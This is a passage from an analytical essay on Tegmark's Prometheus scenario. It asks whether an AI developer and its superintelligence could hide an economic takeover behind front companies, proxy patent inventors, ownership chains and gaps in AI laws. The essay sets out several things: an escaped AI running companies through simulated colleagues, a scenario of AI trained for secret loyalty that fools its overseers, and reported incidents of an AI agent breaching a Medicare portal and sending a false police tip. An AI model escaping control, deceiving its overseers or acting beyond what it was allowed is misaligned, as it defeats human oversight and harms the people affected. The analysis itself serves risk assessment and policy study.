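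He originally estimated that capital would take about a year to double after human-level AI arrived. He later added that the more powerful AI at the end of a software explosion was a better basis for the estimate, which made the scenario more plausible. He still considers the scenario plausible but unlikely overall. The Omegas would find it harder, because they would need more than thirteen doublings instead of nine if they spent a full year's media revenue on factories.

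### Selling the AI or keeping it

The Omegas sell only what Prometheus makes, never access to it, whereas today's AI companies mostly sell access to their models. Verdict reported in February 2026 that customers were putting more than 10 billion tokens a minute through Google's models using its API. A drug company or battery maker that pays for a model can use it to compete with anyone, including the model's maker. Davidson points out that selling access also helps rival developers, who can train their own models on the answers.

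AI companies sell access to their models because they need the income and because a competitor would probably sell it if they didn't. As long as other models are nearly as good, a developer that keeps its best model to itself gives up revenue without depriving its rivals of much. Keeping the model private would make more sense if it were far ahead. Davidson describes a scenario in which American AI systems teach workers in German factories to build better machines. If several AI companies competed for the business, the German firms might keep most of the gains, but a single AI company could charge monopoly prices and take most of them. The Omegas also own the factories, so they don't have to share the gains with anyone.

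Some companies already use their AI to develop their own products. Alphabet set up Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to design drugs. In 2024, Isomorphic and Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts how proteins and drug molecules fit together, but they didn't let other companies use it commercially. Within about six months, the start-up Chai Discovery and a team at MIT had each released a model of similar accuracy. Periodic Labs, founded by former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers, raised $300 million in 2025 to have AI direct experiments in its own laboratories. One of its first aims is to develop better superconductors. These companies do similar work to the Omegas' front companies, but they are open about their purpose and have many competitors.

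Google also kept its AI chips to itself at first, using them for more than a year before announcing them in 2016. It now rents them to other companies, including Anthropic, one of its main rivals in AI, something the Omegas would never have done.

### Signs that a monopoly is forming

The clearest sign of the kind of growth Davidson describes would be a growing gap between the best developer and the next best, such as a lead that went from a few months to a year or more while AI was doing most of the leader's research. Outsiders would need to know about unreleased models to measure the gap properly.

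Another possible warning sign is the leader no longer offering its strongest model to customers while using it to develop its own drugs, materials or machines. A developer can have good safety reasons for holding a model back, so a short delay wouldn't mean much, but a long one combined with a rapid move into other industries would be more worrying. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends ensuring that many parties, within and across countries, continue to have access to the best AI. Other warning signs would be one company buying most of the world's AI chips, or prices that stopped falling while the cost of running the models continued to drop.

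The last sign would be the products. Specialist firms rarely lose to newcomers in batteries, solar power, wire and medicine all at once. If one owner were behind all the newcomers, their success would be hard to explain without some general advantage in research. In Tegmark's story, the public sees the newcomers win, but the battery firm in South Korea and the solar firm in Finland appear unrelated.

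## Whether the AI and its owners could stay hidden

To make the battery firm and the solar firm look unrelated, the Omegas have to keep four secrets, and different people could uncover each one.

| Secret | Who could notice | What the Omegas do about it |
|---|---|---|
| That Prometheus exists | Colleagues, families, Amazon, rival AI companies, intelligence services | Pass for dreamers decades from success, tell their families they are on a company retreat, and later pay for a disinformation campaign |
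| Who invents the products | Engineers, patent examiners, rivals | Credit Prometheus's reports to researchers at other sites and file patents through proxies |
| Who owns the firms | Banks, tax and competition authorities, journalists, the Omegas' own lawyers | Put chains of intermediaries between themselves and each firm |
| What the data centres compute | Builders, operators, suppliers, intelligence services | Present the sites as commercial cloud services and handle all sales remotely |

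### The people who know

Tegmark never says how many Omegas there are, but all of them know about Prometheus. Their chief executive picked them partly for their idealism. In the text that Nautilus reprinted, he warns them that powerful governments would do almost anything, including kidnapping, to shut the project down or steal the code. That gives them a good reason to keep quiet, but a single slip would expose the project. If thirty people knew, and each had a 1% chance a year of giving the secret away, it would have about a 22% chance of lasting five years. If each person's chance were 0.1% a year, that figure would be about 86%.

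Amazon could have discovered the Omegas even if nobody revealed the secret. In the first weekend, it rents them their computers and also runs the website where they earn money under thousands of invented names. Amazon has records of both the rentals and the payments, and a routine fraud check might have connected them.

Tegmark himself thinks it would be hard to hide such a large project from state surveillance even in 2017, and that progress in AI may make it harder. In chapter 4 he imagines armed federal agents raiding the company, arresting the Omegas and taking Prometheus for the government. The agents might really be working for a foreign government or a competitor. So even a well-intentioned chief executive might not get to decide how Prometheus is used. But a government that seized Prometheus would have its own reasons for secrecy. It could leave the front companies running, and the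 public might never notice the change of owner.

The secret would be safer in Tegmark's second version, in which Prometheus escapes and runs the companies itself. Prometheus needs far fewer lawyers, and because it simulates its spokespeople's colleagues, nobody who works for it knows enough to betray it. The simulated colleagues are easier to believe than they were in 2017. In early 2024, fraudsters got an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong to transfer about $25 million after a video call with faked colleagues. Fooling someone for years would be harder, since most people eventually expect to meet their boss in person.

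### Patents and the false inventors

Prometheus couldn't be named as the inventor on an American patent. A US appeals court held that an inventor must be a natural person, according to the summary in Justia's *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The applicant had listed a program called DABUS as the only inventor of two inventions. The US patent office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. A person must have conceived the invention, meaning that their idea of the complete, working invention was definite enough that building it would take only ordinary skill.

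The Omegas' engineers would have trouble meeting this test. An inventor may take ideas from books and other people, but someone who reads a finished design in a report probably hasn't conceived it. The cover story makes this worse, because the engineers believe that colleagues at another site had the idea. An honest engineer would name those colleagues, but they either don't exist or would deny having the idea, so someone would have to lie on the form.

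An examiner probably wouldn't catch the lie, because the patent office generally presumes that the named inventors are the real ones. Lawsuits would be more dangerous, because a rival accused of infringing a patent can question the inventors under oath and ask for their laboratory records. A patent that names the wrong people can be invalid. The Omegas have patents in every area of technology, so they could expect many such cases. Prometheus might avoid the problem by ending each report one step early and letting an engineer work out the rest. The engineer might then be the real inventor, but the work would go more slowly.

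Patents also make the inventions public. Under the U.S. Code (2011), the patent office normally publishes an application promptly after 18 months. If the Omegas filed one six months after launch, anyone could read it by the end of the second year, and it would have to explain how to make the invention. Rivals would also see unknown firms solving famous problems in unrelated fields, with no record of failed attempts or earlier papers.

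USPTO's *Requests for Nonpublication* (2022) says that an applicant can ask the office not to publish, but must certify that it won't seek a patent for the same invention in countries that publish after 18 months. That wouldn't suit the Omegas, who file worldwide. The office also withholds applications that would harm national security if published, and must by law identify them promptly, according to the text in PolicyRisk's *Title 35, Patents*. Withholding an application would hide the invention from competitors but draw the attention of officials who could investigate its source. The Omegas run less risk with their best computer hardware, which they never sell.

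### The owners behind the firms

A beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, whoever's name is on the paperwork. Under a 2021 law, many American companies had to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau. Supporters said this would help the authorities uncover the abuse of shell companies (Leddy, *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*). The Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026. It also said FinCEN would delete what US persons had already reported (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026).

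The Omegas' drug companies in Boston and California would therefore have nothing to file. Foreign companies registered in the United States must still report their foreign owners, but not their American ones. If the Omegas are American, they could own the Boston firm through a foreign company without being reported.

The European Union has kept its registers of companies' beneficial owners but restricted who can see them. A 2015 directive required member states to set them up, according to Transparency International EU's *EU legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026). A 2018 directive opened them to the public, but the EU's highest court ended public access in 2022. Since then, journalists and campaigners have had to show a "legitimate interest" to see them.

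Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules* describes the group's attempts to get ownership data from 14 countries in 2025. Ireland and Hungary refused outright. The group also tested Finland, where Tegmark's solar firm is, and Germany, where his wire firm is. Finland gave clear instructions, said it would answer within two or three days, and charged €200 for general access. Germany charged only €1.65 per extract, before tax, but months later it still hadn't answered a request made in March. A reporter might have learned the solar firm's registered owner within a week and heard nothing about the wire firm.

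Under rules due by July 2026, reporters who cover money laundering and related crimes no longer have to prove their interest case by case. They can search the registers directly and see past owners. Some countries may miss the deadline, since the European Commission had already begun proceedings against 11 over an earlier one. These rules don't cover the battery firm in South Korea.

Even a good register contains only what companies report, and the Omegas could name a proxy. That would be illegal, and a bank might discover it, because banks have to check who owns their corporate customers. The secret could also get out through the Omegas' lawyers, who know that the firms share an owner. In 2016 the Panama Papers, 11.5 million files leaked from one Panamanian law firm, exposed people behind many of the more than 200,000 offshore companies in its records.

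Competition authorities would have little to review at first, because the Omegas mostly start new firms instead of merging existing ones. But the firms behave oddly alike. Most stay off the stock market and give the same reason, they spend unusually large sums on community projects, and nearly all later back the same Humanitarian Alliance. Tegmark even implies that some of the hidden ownership is discovered, because struggling broadcasters sell their news channels to consortiums that "later turned out to be controlled by the Omegas". He doesn't say who finds out, or why nobody then looks into the other firms.

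### The data centres and the AI laws

The data centres would be easy to spot in satellite images. Tegmark makes them largely solar-powered, and a site that drew 100 megawatts around the clock would need roughly ten square kilometres of panels. The images wouldn't show what the machines were computing, but the people who run the sites might wonder why they never hear from a customer, and rival cloud companies might wonder who the customers are.

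Since *Life 3.0* came out, lawmakers have begun to require AI developers to disclose what they are doing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its strictest rules to developers of "frontier models" whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. After three months, the Omegas' media company takes in that much in about five days. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), affiliates include firms under common control "through one or more intermediaries", and Tegmark describes the Omegas' empire in almost exactly this way.

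It is less certain whether Prometheus would count as a frontier model. The law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The fastest supercomputer of 2016 did about 10¹⁷ calculations a second, so it would have needed about 32 years to reach that threshold. In a 60-hour weekend it would have done about 1/4,600 of the calculations required. An AI that improved mainly through better software could therefore become superintelligent before the law applied to it. But the law also counts later training, so the new data centres would probably take Prometheus past the threshold.

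The Omegas would then have to publish their policy for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using the model inside the company. About every three months, they would also have to send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of those internal risks. The office keeps these summaries confidential. The law requires a public report on a model only when the developer makes it available to others, which the Omegas never do. The public would learn that the company was training a large model and had a safety policy, but not how capable the model was.

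The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires a privately held large developer to file a list of everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The list doesn't cover companies the developer owns, so an honest filing could name the people behind Prometheus without mentioning the battery firm. The law also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The media company's Manhattan office wouldn't bring Prometheus under it if the computers were elsewhere.

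The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which the media company earns in about fourteen minutes. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or about $1.1 billion for the media company. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that the Act also has developers report to regulators instead of the public. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself.

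The Omegas could argue that the European law doesn't apply because they never put Prometheus on the market. The Act's preamble exempts models for purely internal use, unless they are essential to a product or service for other people. Prometheus makes films for European viewers and designs panels for a Finnish firm, so the exemption might not apply.

All these laws rely heavily on developers coming forward, which people who invent thousands of false identities may not do. The laws would still matter to an employee with doubts, because SB 53 protects whistleblowers and the employee could report a missing filing without proving that the company had built a superintelligence.

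### What readers and other stories make of the secrecy

In a 2023 article for Warp News, written during the debate about pausing the development of powerful AI, Mathias Sundin argued that real developers work in the open and that the Omegas would have been exposed. He has a point about today's well-known companies, which are open about the models they sell, but outsiders can infer little from that about the models these companies hold back.

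Johnson (2026), in *Review of Max Tegmark's 'Life 3.0'*, sees the quiet economic route to power as the story's lasting lesson. He finds the same theme in the takeover story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, where the AI also gains power through business that nobody would expect to lead there. The law gives this view some support, because a regulator can ask a battery firm about safety, tax and ownership but has no obvious reason to ask whether its inventions are part of a plan to take over the world.

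In a 2025 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum about a shorter period of secrecy, the opening essay judged it somewhat unlikely but plausible that an AI company could hide an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI research. A few scientists could direct thousands of AI workers, which can't leave the building and whose memories the company can erase. The company could pay for the work by selling weaker models or competing in a business such as quantitative finance. If an employee raised the alarm, the public might dismiss the warning as hype. One commenter replied that a whistleblower would need proof, such as the AI's research or internal messages. Another doubted that progress would be so sudden, and added that if only one or two companies could achieve it, governments could watch those companies.

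For the essay's argument to hold, the secret has to last only a few months, and few people outside the company would have to be involved. The front-company phase takes years and requires engineers, lawyers, factories and customers. AI workers could replace some of the Omegas' researchers, but not everyone who builds and sells batteries.

Much less has to stay hidden in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario by the research group AI Futures Project. Everyone knows about the company and its AI. The chief executive uses one copy of the AI, which never refuses him and keeps no logs, to secretly train the company's other models to be loyal to him. Each model passes the loyalty on to its successor. The government sets up an oversight committee, and rival companies test the AI, but by then it is capable enough to fool them.

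Members of AI Futures Project guess that, if AI itself doesn't take over, the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator is between 2% and 20%. That range covers any way it might happen, not just this story. The story also assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they want but can't reliably check which goals it has, and the group admits that these assumptions are in some tension. Still, the plot looks easier to hide than Tegmark's, because only the chief executive and the AI have to know. Company registers and patent records wouldn't help expose it. Investigators would have to inspect the AI's training and goals. The group recommends early transparency and close oversight of everyone at such companies, including the chief executive.

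### What AI companies kept back in 2026

By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in cryptography and told the US government about them. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says the companies restricted access to the findings. They are withholding the details, but the public knows that the findings exist and who made them. The Omegas publish their inventions but hide where they came from, which is harder in one way because rivals can buy and study every product.

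One of OpenAI's AI agents broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but nobody told the Australian government until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). SB 53's 15-day deadline might not have helped even if the breach had been in California, because the law's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, or an AI that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. For the same reason, the Omegas could run Prometheus for years with no incident to report, as long as it stayed confined and hurt nobody.

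Another case suggests that people can have evidence of an AI's actions without recognising it. In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, where it was marked as spam. The police later complained that it took two months for anyone to detect and report the mistake, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

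These secrets lasted only months, and all of them involved companies already famous for powerful AI. But even the Omegas' colleagues think the team is decades from success. Someone who suspected that an AI had designed the Finnish solar panel would probably question a better-known laboratory first.
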